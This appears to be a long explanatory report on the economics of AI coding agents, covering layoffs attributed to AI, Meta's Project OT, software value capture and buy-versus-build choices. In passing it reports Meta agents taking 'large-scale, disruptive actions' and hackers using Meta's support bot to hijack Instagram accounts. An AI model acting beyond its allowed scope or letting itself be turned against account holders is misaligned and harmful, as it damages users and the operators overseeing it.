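A company's need for money is harder to detect as a cause of layoffs, because the company can present the cuts as progress. In another survey Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it was received better than financial constraints. This doesn't mean that AI played no part. Andy Challenger said in April that, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs, the money for them was going to AI.

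Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, shows the limits of this motive. It plans to spend at least $130 billion in 2026 on AI chips and other infrastructure, and it cut about 8,000 jobs in May. If each of those employees cost $500,000 a year, which is only a guess, the cuts would save $4 billion a year, or about 3% of the planned spending. Layoffs on this scale can reassure investors who worry about costs, but they would pay for only a small part of the infrastructure.

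### Reasons to play AI down

In March 2025, New York added a box for AI-related layoffs to the form companies must use to notify the state of large layoffs. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none of them ticked the box. By late May 2026, only the coffee maker Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 workers out of about 25,000 in all the notices.

That is 0.2% of the workers, while employers nationwide blamed AI for 21% of the cuts they announced in the first 11 months of 2026. The periods and places differ, but hardly enough to explain a hundredfold gap. Companies probably explain layoffs differently to investors than to the state.

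The form isn't necessarily the more accurate of the two. An employer gains little by ticking the box and may expect questions from lawmakers, unions or the press. Employees who think AI will replace them may also refuse to help develop it. TechSpot reports that while Meta was planning deep cuts, its leaders told senior managers to say jobs would "evolve" because of AI.

An employer can also leave AI out of its explanation for layoffs without lying. Suppose AI makes a company's developers 10% more productive, but the company keeps them all because business is good. A year later, sales fall and it dismisses ten of them. It will probably blame the economy, although it might have kept some of those ten without AI.

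Something like this happened with earlier automation. Lichtenberg cites research by the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs, who found that automation disrupts few jobs while the economy is healthy and many more during slowdowns. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and didn't recover afterwards. If AI follows the same pattern, many of the layoffs it makes possible will come in the next recession, when companies can blame the economy instead.

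### Block, Snap and Intuit

Narayanan and Kapoor examined three software companies whose layoffs the press linked to AI in 2026. They conclude that all three cases were "AI washing", which means blaming AI for cuts made for other reasons.

| Company | Jobs cut | What the chief executive said | Circumstances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block (payment apps) | 4,000 in February, about 40% of staff | AI allows "smaller and flatter teams" | Staff had more than tripled during the pandemic; heavy financial pressure |
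| Snap (owner of Snapchat) | About 1,000 in April | Mainly AI, which generated 65% of new code | A loss every full year since 2017; share price down over 30% in 2026; an activist investor demanding cost cuts |
| Intuit (tax and accounting software) | About 3,000 in May, 17% of staff | "None of it had to do with AI" | New deals with Anthropic and OpenAI; cuts aimed at coordination roles and layers of management |

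At Block, overhiring could explain all of the layoffs. A company that triples its staff and then dismisses 40% still has 80% more people than it started with. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist there, wrote that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI. She was not a neutral observer, since she had turned down a 75% raise and quit, but she had no obvious financial reason to say this.

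Jack Dorsey, Block's founder, pointed to improvements in AI models in late 2025, only a few months before the February announcement. That is very little time to automate the work of 4,000 people and check that the results hold up. Dorsey may sincerely have believed that AI would soon make up for the missing staff. Aaron Levie, another technology executive, thinks chief executives are especially prone to overestimating AI in this way because they can build a quick prototype with it but don't see the 90% of the work needed to finish the product.

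Snap's case is less clear than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. They note that 150 of the jobs were in one division, augmented reality, and covered many kinds of role, whereas cuts caused by AI should fall on programmers throughout the company. That is a sensible test, but it doesn't cover the other 850 or so jobs. The investor's campaign is stronger evidence against Snap's explanation, because it gave Snap a reason to cut costs whatever its AI tools could do. But the investor may have pushed harder because it believed AI had made the cuts possible, in which case both explanations would be partly true. The 65% figure is weak support for Snap's argument, since developers spend much of their time on work other than writing code.

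Intuit removed layers of management and said AI had nothing to do with it. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, also wanted flatter teams, but he credited AI. Narayanan and Kapoor believe Intuit's denial and reject Block's claim. They may well be right about both companies, but both statements are chief executives' accounts of their own decisions. Intuit had just signed deals with two AI companies, so its managers may have expected to need less coordination in future.

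Sales after the layoffs won't quickly show whether AI made up for the lost workers, because customers of a payment app or a tax program keep paying for some time even if new features stop coming. A company that had hired far too many people could also lose a third of them and release as much software as before without AI's help. To show that AI made the difference, a company would have to do better than similar companies that made equally deep cuts but used AI less.

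### Salesforce's hiring freeze

Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff said the customer-management software company would add no software engineers in the coming year because AI had made its existing ones over 30% more productive, according to Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026).

Nobody loses a job this way. If the 30% figure is right and Salesforce replaces every engineer who leaves, it will produce 30% more software. If it replaces nobody and 12% leave in a year, it will still produce about 14% more (0.88 × 1.3 = 1.14). So if we take Benioff's statement at face value, Salesforce will use about half of its gain, or more, to make more software.

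Salesforce's main example to support the 30% is a project to move 33 API endpoints, the points where other programs connect to its software, to a newer system. Its teams had estimated the work would take 231 days and finished it in 13 with Claude Code. Engineers defined the task, wrote rules and example solutions, and reviewed the results, while agents repeatedly built, tested and corrected the code. Salesforce says the new version caused fewer incidents than a traditional migration.

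But 231 days was the planned length, and nobody knows how long the project would really have taken. The project was also ideal for an agent, because it had many similar pieces and tests that showed whether each one was right. Even if the 18-fold speed-up is accurate, its effect on total output depends on how much of engineers' time goes to such projects. If they take up 5% of it, finishing them 18 times faster raises total output by about 5%. To raise output by 30%, they would have to take up about a quarter.

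The true gain could still be 30%, since engineers also use AI for other work. But both figures come from Salesforce. If the 30% measures code instead of finished features, the gain in software that customers can use is probably much smaller.

### Meta's Project OT

Meta considered far deeper cuts, which the Reuters journalist Katie Paul described in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). She drew on scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, and on interviews with more than 20 people who knew the company.

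In January 2026, Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's other top executives drew up Project OT (Organization Transformation). Under the plan, AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller teams would supervise the agents. The idea came partly from Asian startups that executives had visited the year before. Meta had also begun its own trial with five teams, each made up of two or three engineers and a designer. They built prototypes in four weeks instead of planning six months ahead.

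Meta executives explored scenarios in which many teams would shrink by up to 60%. Meta told Reuters that it had never planned to dismiss 60% of its staff, because the scenarios covered only some units and included transfers, according to InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026). One human resources executive expected a cut at least as large as the one three years earlier, when Meta dismissed about 25% of its employees. The layoffs would come in two rounds, in May and November, and Meta would also close open positions and push out people it rated as poor performers.

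On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November round of layoffs. Meta went ahead with the first round the next day, laying off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its staff, and moved another 7,000 into AI roles that week (Stan, 2026, *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*). Many of the engineers who moved began preparing training data for AI models. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, estimates in *The Pulse* (2026) that infrastructure and product teams lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to these transfers. Some teams shrank by 30% to 40% in all and struggled to keep up with their work.

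Reuters couldn't establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. Stan writes that Meta gave up because the technology didn't deliver, but other reasons are possible. Employees were in open revolt, partly because Meta planned to record their keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI agents. The share of employees who felt positive about the company fell from 74% to 55%. Investors were also asking what Meta had gained from its spending on AI.

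### More code, more features and more incidents

Meta's internal posts, as TechSpot summarises them, included these comparisons with a year earlier.

| Measure | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| New or improved features released to users | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Time employees spent responding to incidents | +70% |

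The drop from 220% to 36% resembles the shrinking gains on GitHub, where a lot of extra code led to few extra releases. But Meta's first two figures don't track the same code through to release. Code changes to internal platforms include maintenance and other work never meant to produce a feature, so we can't tell how much of the extra code was wasted.

Incidents rose about as much as features did, so the number per feature stayed roughly the same, while the number per code change fell by more than half. The time spent on each incident rose by about 21% (1.7 ÷ 1.4 = 1.21), possibly because incidents became more serious or because the people who would have known how to fix them had left.

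AI may have caused all four increases, but Meta changed too many things at once for the totals to show it. Teams that work in four-week cycles may release more features simply because each one is smaller. Some incidents may have happened because experienced engineers had moved to other work, and Orosz spoke with teams that had lost people with critical knowledge this way. There is also no comparison group of similar teams that carried on as before.

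The dates suggest that AI was at least partly responsible for the incidents. In March, two months before the layoffs, infrastructure teams warned about reliability problems linked to AI-generated code. In April, an internal post said that poorly supervised agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". In *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (2026), Orosz dates the upheaval in Meta's engineering teams to around April, which is too late to explain the March warning.

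The best-known failure came in June, when hackers used Meta's AI customer support bot to take over prominent Instagram accounts, including the old Obama White House account. The incident shows the danger of giving a bot control over accounts, but it isn't evidence of whether agents write worse code than people do.

### Can a smaller staff produce as much?

Meta comes closest to an example. If it kept releasing 36% more features after cutting 10% of its staff, it would have released about 51% more features per employee (1.36 ÷ 0.9 = 1.51). But much of that growth may have come before the cuts, and people who had left may have built many of the features released in the months after the layoffs.

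The smaller size of some AI-native startups, compared with others of the same age, doesn't settle the question either, because those companies started small. After a layoff, the remaining developers have to work out what their former colleagues' code was meant to do.

Zuckerberg acknowledged in July that agents hadn't improved as quickly as he had expected. He predicted more benefits within three to six months, or by January 2027. If Meta releases more features by then, the increase would be hard to attribute to AI without a comparison inside the company. At least 11 units had switched to small AI-based teams by June, so Meta could compare their features and incidents with those of units that hadn't. That comparison would still be biased in AI's favour if executives had started with the units where they thought it would work best.

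## Who keeps the value of cheaper software?

If a company makes as much software as before with a smaller staff, its costs fall right away, but its profits stay higher only if competitors can't do the same. They usually can, because anyone can subscribe to Claude Code or Copilot.

The invented company with 100 developers could save $4.6 million a year, or 9.2% of its $50 million in revenue. Suppose it and nine competitors sell hotel-booking software, and all ten use the same AI tools and save the same share of revenue. One cuts its price by 3% to win customers and still earns more per customer than it did before AI. The others match the cut, then undercut each other again. The price can keep falling until it is 9.2% lower, when the companies' profits are back where they were before AI and the hotels get the whole saving. If the companies compete by adding features instead, the hotels get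 better software at the old price, and profits still don't rise.

Prices fall more slowly when customers find it hard to switch. If a hotel pays $10,000 a year for its booking system, a competitor that passes on the full saving can charge it $920 less. But if moving the bookings and retraining the staff costs $2,000, the hotel would need more than two years to recover that, so its present supplier can keep the old price for a while. A new hotel has nothing to move and will get the lower price. A head start also helps a supplier, as it may have helped the startups in the INSEAD experiment, but only until competitors learn the same methods.

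### Profit goes to whoever owns the scarce part

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece asked why firms often earn little from their innovations while customers and imitators benefit. His later revision, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, begins with the British company EMI, which developed the CAT scanner, the greatest advance in radiology since X-rays. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973, lost its lead within six years, and had left the business to later entrants by the eighth. IBM's 1981 personal computer contained nothing very advanced but was a great success.

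Teece's explanation starts with how easily others can copy the innovation. If a patent or a secret protects it well, the inventor has time to arrange what else is needed to sell it. Such protection is rare, and when copying is easy, profit depends on what he calls complementary assets, the other things a company needs to sell the product, such as marketing, manufacturing and after-sales support. These give no company an advantage if every competitor can get them, but when they are scarce, their owners can keep much of the profit even if someone else had the idea. IBM made money from FORTRAN in roughly this way, by supplying the language with the computers it rented out.

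AI coding tools make software easier to copy, so by this argument they should make the rest of the business more valuable. A competitor with a good coding agent could reproduce a hotel-booking company's screens in a few weeks, but it would still lack salespeople whom hotel managers know, links to travel websites, years of booking data, and staff who answer the phone when a payment fails.

That favours established companies, but Teece also gives a reason why newcomers might do better than before. Early in a product's life, nobody knows which design customers will settle on, and an innovator who can try several is more likely to find it. An aircraft maker can't afford to try several, because one design costs over a billion dollars. With coding agents, a startup can show users five versions of a booking screen in the time it once took to build one. Its imitators can work just as fast, so the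 advantage may be brief.

Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in American business outside farming had kept about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations since the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Innovators kept about 7% in the first year, and their extra profit then shrank by 20% a year as patents expired and competitors copied the product or improved on it.

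If an innovation were worth $100 million a year to society, the innovator would keep $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and $4.5 million in the third. After 15 years, the innovator would have kept about $34 million of the $1.5 billion total, or 2.3%.

The share of value that inventors keep varies widely around the average. Drug companies with strong patents can keep a large share, while better weather forecasting, which relies on public knowledge, mostly benefits users. A company that only uses AI coding tools is in a weaker position than these inventors because competitors can buy the same tools at the same time. It will probably struggle to keep even 2% for long unless it already owns something scarce.

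### What the toolmakers earn

Toolmakers get paid whether or not their customers earn anything from the software. Claude Code's annualized revenue had reached $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to 鲍's profile of the competing code editor Cursor, *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*. That was about $500 million more than Cursor's.

Cursor later reached a reported $2.7 billion a year in revenue with 700 employees. That is nearly $4 million per employee, which would have been high even among the AI-native companies whose revenue impressed the investor at Andreessen Horowitz. But Cursor's gross margins were negative, meaning it spent more to provide the product than customers paid for it.

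Cursor had the customers but relied on Anthropic's models, which for a while were scarcer. An employee familiar with the figures said Cursor had once supplied 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's executives had privately assured Cursor that Claude Code was mostly a research project. When Claude Code took off, many developers announced on social media that they were cancelling Cursor and switching to it.

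It may not have been scarce for long. In January 2026 Cursor's chief executive told staff that the company had to build its own models. Cursor started from an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot and had released version 2.5 of its own model by May. But it still needed computing power. In April it gave SpaceX the right to buy the company for $60 billion, in a deal that also promised Cursor access to computers.

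Anthropic's revenue has grown faster still. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). These figures cover everything Anthropic sells, so only part of the money comes from coding.

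Anthropic told investors it made an adjusted profit in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the margin at 11%, or a profit of about $1.8 billion. The adjusted figure excludes some costs, and Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, reported growing losses. The net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half looks far worse than it was because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge on notes that had risen in value.

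Anthropic passes most of its revenue on to others, whichever measure of profit is used. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or about 12 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Part of what a software company pays for Claude therefore goes to data centre owners and chipmakers.

Competition limits the toolmakers too. The growth rate Mowshowitz gives implies that Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, after rising about 145% in the second. He attributes the slowdown mainly to customers who disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, and says seasonal effects may also have contributed. Azhar (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of the company's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Many of the customers using those models may have switched from older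 Claude models. Still, a company whose products age this fast has to keep developing new ones to maintain its position, whereas the average innovator in Nordhaus's data lost only a fifth of its extra profit each year.

Investors seem to expect Anthropic to do much better than that average. Nolan reported in October that its stock market listing could value it at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, at least 200 times its annualized adjusted profit for the third quarter. They may be right, since even a small share of an enormous benefit is a lot of money. But Nordhaus's figures suggest that investors greatly overestimated innovators' share in the late 1990s. The value of American technology companies rose by close to $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000, which would have made sense if innovators kept 90% of the benefit. Based on his estimates of what they keep, the rise should have been about $400 billion.

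### Employers push back on the bills

Toolmakers charge companies largely by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Tokenminimizing* that agents, which call a model repeatedly, tripled companies' AI bills even as the price per token fell sharply. If the price fell by 90%, for example, a tripled bill would mean 30 times as many tokens. By June, the companies most enthusiastic about AI were spending $7,500 per employee per month.

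That is $90,000 a year, which takes a lot of extra work to justify. The table shows how much more finished software a developer who costs $200,000 a year would have to produce to cover various bills, assuming the extra software is worth what it would have cost to make by hand.

| AI spending per developer per year | Gain needed to break even |
| --- | --- |
| $120 (Copilot's launch price) | 0.06% |
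| $10,000 | 5% |
| $60,000 | 30% |
| $90,000 | 45% |

At the invented company, where developers become 30% more productive, an AI bill of $90,000 per developer would be one and a half times the value of the gain. The $7,500 figure covers all employees and all AI use, so some of these companies may spend even more on each developer. Most companies spend far less. The median smaller company in the survey of finance executives planned to spend $357 per employee in all of 2026.

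Large employers began to limit AI use in the first half of 2026. AT&T restricted some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, and Meta, Uber and Walmart set caps. A year earlier, some companies had ranked employees on leaderboards by how many tokens they used.

Amazon had an unofficial leaderboard of this kind, called Kirorank. Employees reportedly ran agents on meaningless tasks to climb it, and Amazon scrapped it in May (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). In late October, the company published new guidelines for its engineers. Terk Terkowitz, a vice president, wrote that counting tokens or lines of code is a "deeply flawed" way to measure productivity, and that turning such counts into targets could raise costs. Under the guidelines, engineers whose work doesn't benefit from AI should document why and tell a manager.

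The guidelines don't cap spending. Terkowitz wrote that measures of AI use still correlate well with the output Amazon cares about, and he encouraged managers to find out why some engineers use so little AI. But *Our most prolific engineers* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying that its most productive engineers' output isn't "defined by the use of AI". Both could be true if good engineers use AI heavily where it helps and don't use it elsewhere.

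A company that caps its spending on AI may still have found it a good purchase overall. An engineer's first $100 of tokens might save a day of work and the last $1,000 might save nothing, so a limit would cut the bill a lot and barely reduce output. Some of the waste is carelessness. Osmonbekov cites a report that one unnamed company spent $500 million on Claude in a month because it had set no limits. Toolmakers can't count on that kind of revenue lasting.

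### Do developers get a share?

A developer who produces 30% more won't necessarily earn more, because an employer only has to match what she could get elsewhere. If other employers have the same tools and need fewer people, her other offers may get worse. Teece's argument implies that the developers most likely to gain are those with rare skills needed alongside agents, such as designing a system or judging whether an agent's code is safe to release.

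So far, pay data don't clearly show that experience has become the scarce input. If it had, older developers' pay should have grown faster than younger developers' pay, but in the ADP payroll records the youngest developers' base pay grew faster for a while. However, age is only a rough stand-in for seniority, and base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a senior developer's income.

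Freelancers have no salary, so changes in demand should affect them sooner than employees. Malo and colleagues collected the latest results of two large freelance marketplaces. At Fiverr, the number of active buyers fell by 21.9% in a year and marketplace revenue fell by 15.5%, while spending per buyer rose. Upwork lost 4.1% of its clients, and the value of work sold there fell by 3.6%.

Fiverr's managers partly blamed AI. Fewer buyers are each spending more, as we would expect if customers had started doing small jobs themselves. But both sites also sell design, writing and much else. Their share prices had been falling well before coding agents arrived, so investors had other worries too.

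### Is it cheaper to buy or to build?

Customers gain when competition lowers prices, and coding agents also give them the option of making the software themselves. Malo, Yu and Qiu express the choice between buying and making software as a comparison of two sums.

cost of buying = subscription + integration + administration + lock-in

cost of building = writing + checking + moving over + hosting + maintenance + expected cost of failure

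Lock-in is the cost of depending on one supplier, for example having to accept a price rise. The expected cost of failure is the chance that the software fails multiplied by the damage a failure would do. The customer has to replace only the functions it uses, which may be a small part of the product.

A small hotel group might pay $1,000 a month for a program that schedules its cleaners. When the contract comes up for renewal, the operations manager might think she could build a replacement with an AI agent.

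| Cost over three years | Buying | Building |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subscription | $36,000 | – |
| Keeping it connected to other systems | $2,000 | – |
| Administration | $3,000 | – |
| Lock-in | $2,000 | – |
| Writing it, including AI charges | – | $4,000 |
| Checking it | – | $5,000 |
| Moving data and staff over | – | $3,000 |
| Hosting, at $50 a month | – | $1,800 |
| Maintenance, at $400 a month | – | $14,400 |
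| A 10% chance of a $40,000 failure | – | $4,000 |
| **Total** | **$43,000** | **$32,200** |

Building is $10,800 cheaper. Before agents, the group might have paid a developer $30,000 to write the program. Building would then have cost $58,200, making it the more expensive option.

Writing the code now makes up about an eighth of the cost of building, so even a free coding agent would save the group only $4,000 more. Maintenance matters much more. If it cost $750 a month instead of $400, the total cost of building would be $44,800 and the group should renew. The group should also renew any software that handles guests' card details, because a failure there might cost $400,000 instead of $40,000, which would raise the total cost of building to $68,200.

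Malo and colleagues also allow for things that are hard to price, such as convenience, control and trust. If having a supplier to call at midnight is worth more than $10,800 to the manager, she should keep the subscription.

The supplier can also respond by cutting its price. At $700 a month, buying would cost the same as building, so an offer slightly below that should keep the customer. The group would then save about $11,000 without writing any code. The supplier may be able to afford the lower price because it spreads development costs over many customers, and agents have reduced those costs too. A customer that could plausibly build its own tool may therefore gain as much as one that does.

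### Many alternatives, few replacements so far

To see whether people are making substitutes for commercial software, Malo and colleagues chose 12 products in advance, including Photoshop, Grammarly, Notion and the screen recorder Screen Studio. They found 575 open-source projects that appeared to do the same core job as one of these products. This count is an upper limit because they matched some projects partly by keyword. When they counted only projects that described themselves as an alternative to the named product, 45 remained.

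About a third of the 575 alternatives appeared after February 2025, when coding agents arrived. These newer alternatives are most common for products that do a narrow job. All six alternatives to Screen Studio are from this period. But QuillBot, which rewrites sentences, got no new alternatives, perhaps because people ask a chatbot instead.

It is less clear that the new projects will last. Among the alternatives that met a strict rule, the recent ones had a median of four contributors and those from before ChatGPT had 167, though the older ones have had years to attract contributors. In autumn 2026, one open-source group used agents to start replacements for 12 major programs, including Photoshop, Excel and AutoCAD, and produced 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days. In its own plans, the group rated the typical program as 50% ready for real work.

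Surveys suggest that some organisations have begun to build software instead of buying it. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had passed up a purchase because they could build instead, but one small feature was enough to count, and nobody measured how much money was involved. Of the 13,338 people who said in Stack Overflow's 2026 developer survey what they build for their own organisations, most write small scripts or internal tools, and only 18.6% said they were replacing a paid supplier.

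Spending data show no general shift from buying software to writing it in-house. Packaged software, which companies buy ready-made, rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that companies write for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. The rest, mainly software that contractors write to order, fell from about 39.7% to 37.1%. If AI agents have hurt anyone's sales, they have probably hurt contractors more than makers of packaged software. But the drop in the contractors' share could have other causes, and the figures stop in 2025, when agents were new.

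Other signs suggest that suppliers have kept most of their business. American software publishers employed 652,900 people in August 2026, less than 2% below their peak in November 2022. Their prices also rose between 2022 and 2024, as most prices did.

Installs through Homebrew, a tool many Mac developers use to add software, show demand for some products. Annual installs of Notion, a program for notes and projects, grew from 6,140 in 2019 to 60,782 in 2026, while its open-source competitor AppFlowy had only 2.4% as many. But Bruno, a free alternative to the developer tool Postman, reached 54% of Postman's installs. Postman's installs more than doubled over the same period, so Bruno may have brought in new users as well as taking some away. Bruno also existed before ChatGPT, so AI may have had little to do with its success.

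### Gains that nobody records

If the hotel manager builds her scheduling program, her supplier loses $12,000 a year in revenue. Her own program adds nothing to the official figures, because they value home-made software mainly by developers' wages. The country now has less software in those figures, although the cleaners have the same schedule and the hotels have more money.

Software that a company builds for itself has a similar effect on the figures. If five developers on unchanged pay use agents to build twice as many internal tools, measured investment in those tools stays about the same. When a small business downloads a free, open-source program because it could never have afforded a paid one, it gains something useful, but nobody receives revenue and no seller loses an existing sale.

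Job figures may not change either. The manager keeps her job, and the supplier won't dismiss a developer over one lost contract. The supplier would have to lose about 17 customers like her before the lost revenue matched the $200,000 cost of one developer. The benefit may eventually appear as higher profits or cheaper rooms, but economists would find it in hotel data and have no reason to connect it with coding agents. If the manager uses the saved time to go home earlier, the benefit won't appear in the data at all.

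Revenue can also overstate the gain. Developers used to answer each other's questions on Stack Overflow for free. New questions were already declining years before ChatGPT, but they then fell faster, from an average of 112,934 a month in 2022 to 986 in September 2026. A developer who now pays $20 a month for a chatbot adds $240 a year to an AI company's revenue. The chatbot probably answers faster and allows more follow-up questions, but some of that $240 pays for answers she used to get for free.

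## Would more capable AI break the comparison with compilers?

Compilers took over most of the coding work, and the number of programmers grew for decades afterwards. People who expect the same from coding agents must assume that an agent is much like a compiler. *LLMs are compilers*, a blog post from the early days of ChatGPT, describes a language model as a compiler that translates English into a programming language. Compilers are so reliable that hardly anyone reads their output any more, and the post predicts that language models will eventually become just as reliable.

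### From a formula to a request

The FORTRAN line TOTAL = RATE * STAY + TAX fully specifies how to calculate a hotel bill. The compiler chooses how the machine does the sum, but any correct choice gives the same total. The request "Let guests split a bill between two cards" leaves open what happens if the second card fails after the first has gone through. The program could refund the first card, ask for another card, or let the guest pay the rest at the desk. An AI agent may ask which option the hotel wants, or it may pick one without asking, in which case the hotel may not find out until a guest complains.

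| | FORTRAN compiler | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What a person provides | A complete program | A goal, often with details missing |
| What the tool chooses | How the machine carries out the program | Often what the program does as well |
| Result of the same input twice | The same program | Often a different program |
| Typical failure | An error message | A program that runs but does something nobody wanted |
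| Other work it can take on | Very little | Testing, review, planning and repairs |

In *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, Loukides (2024) thought unpredictability was the main obstacle. A company has to know exactly what its software does, and it finds out by reading the code. If a team kept only its English instructions and regenerated the code after every change, it might get a different program each time and couldn't tell whether it had fixed a bug or just moved it. Setting the model's randomness to zero wouldn't help much, because the code would still change with the wording of the request or the next model.

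Teams mostly avoid this problem by keeping the code. The agent edits the existing program, the team saves the new version, and an ordinary compiler translates it predictably. Loukides also points out that early compilers had bugs, and programmers had to go back to assembly language to see why a program had failed. So the agents' errors may be temporary, as the compilers' were, but instructions will still leave out decisions, such as what to do when the second card fails, and even a perfect agent will have to make them.

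A programmer hired to add bill-splitting would face the same choice, and two programmers would probably write different programs. In this respect an agent is more like an employee than a compiler. A good enough agent might do a programmer's whole job, which FORTRAN could never have done no matter how much it improved.

### The difficulty Brooks expected to remain

In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), the computer scientist Fred Brooks divided the difficulties of software into two kinds. Essential difficulties, such as working out all the rules for a hotel bill and how they interact, belong to the problem itself. Accidental difficulties, such as having to write those rules in machine language, come from the tools. High-level languages removed accidental difficulty, and Brooks reports that most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. He expected later tools to achieve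 less because the biggest accidental difficulties were already gone.

His argument rests on simple arithmetic. If a tool removes a share *p* of all the work and leaves the rest unchanged, the greatest possible speed-up is

1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

A tenfold gain therefore requires *p* to be at least nine-tenths. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 paper which found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. If coding took no time, they would work between 1.1 and 2.6 times as fast.

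Brooks expected little from AI. Programs that wrote other programs already existed for sorting and for some equations, where a few numbers describe the problem and experts know which method suits it. He found it hard even to imagine how anyone could extend this to ordinary software, which coding agents now write.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its engineers' most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged the results, so the figure may be too high. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers, and in about two hours Claude found the setting that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two or three days.

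Brooks thought tools couldn't reduce the essential difficulty of software, in which he included specification, design and testing. Agents have already begun to reduce it in design and testing, but they have made less progress on what he called the hardest part, deciding precisely what to build. He wrote that clients don't know what they want and can't fully specify a system until they have tried some versions of it. Agents help a bit here too, because they can build versions quickly, and Brooks himself recommended quick prototypes so that clients could try them. But somebody still has to show the hotel manager the prototype and work out why she dislikes it.

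### Why deciding and delivering may stay human

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the work differently, into a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Deciding includes planning and specification, execution includes design and writing the code, and delivery includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. They think making execution instant and perfect would change little, because AI has already compressed most of it. Since they count design as execution, they credit AI with more than Brooks thought possible.

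Narayanan and Kapoor expect the other two layers to resist automation even by much better models. Their argument about deciding is that once AI can make a decision well, every company can get the same answer, so it no longer gives anyone a competitive advantage. If ten hotel-booking companies ask an agent which features to add and get the same list, each needs people who can think of something that isn't on it. People then make decisions at a higher level, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no end to this because software keeps getting more complex.

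They expect delivery to remain a human job because somebody has to be accountable. Today's models are too unreliable for anyone to release critical software without checking it. If models become reliable enough, society can still keep people responsible through law and professional norms, and liability law already does much of this. They compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls the machine but doesn't do the lifting.

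Records of how people use agents fit this description fairly well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

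Narayanan and Kapoor also cite SWE-chat, a collection of sessions from open-source developers who volunteered to log their work and so may not be typical. Only 44% of the agents' code survived into the developers' commits, and the developers asked for help understanding existing code more often than they asked for new code. Vibe-coded commits introduced security holes at nine times the rate of commits written by people alone. Three Carnegie Mellon professors quoted in *Software Development Is Becoming a Hybrid Human AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise expect reading and criticising code to matter more than writing it.

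All of this shows how people work with current agents, but the argument is about much better ones. The point about competition explains why a company would want better decisions than its rivals, but not how many people it would need to make them. If agents handle the ordinary decisions for five products, one person with good judgement might be enough for all five.

### Handing over decisions and checks

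Companies can also hand decisions to agents. A hotel-booking company could let agents choose what happens when a card fails and accept an occasional bad choice in return for speed. In a study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, more than half involved handing over consequential tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). The study covers far more than software, and willingness to delegate doesn't mean the results were good. But the company that let almost a third of its pull requests through without human review had made this kind of choice about code.

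Accountability may not protect many jobs either. A court can hold a company liable for a faulty program whether one engineer checked it or ten, and general liability leaves the company free to decide how to check its product. The law would preserve more jobs if it required a qualified person to examine each release, as it does for some work in other professions.

Anthropic has some evidence on how well AI can check code. An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change there before it can merge. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. That is useful because engineers had missed these bugs, but two-thirds would still have got through. If code and bugs both grew eightfold, a reviewer this good would still leave more than five times as many incidents (8 × 2/3 ≈ 5.3). The test looked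 only at bugs that had already caused trouble, so it doesn't show how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

A better reviewer wouldn't catch every kind of mistake. Suppose an agent misreads the hotel's request for bill-splitting and writes code that refunds the wrong card. If the same agent writes the tests, it may well test for the wrong refund, and the program will pass. Another model would probably do no better with only the same ambiguous request. Someone has to find out what the hotel wanted, though in principle an agent could ask.

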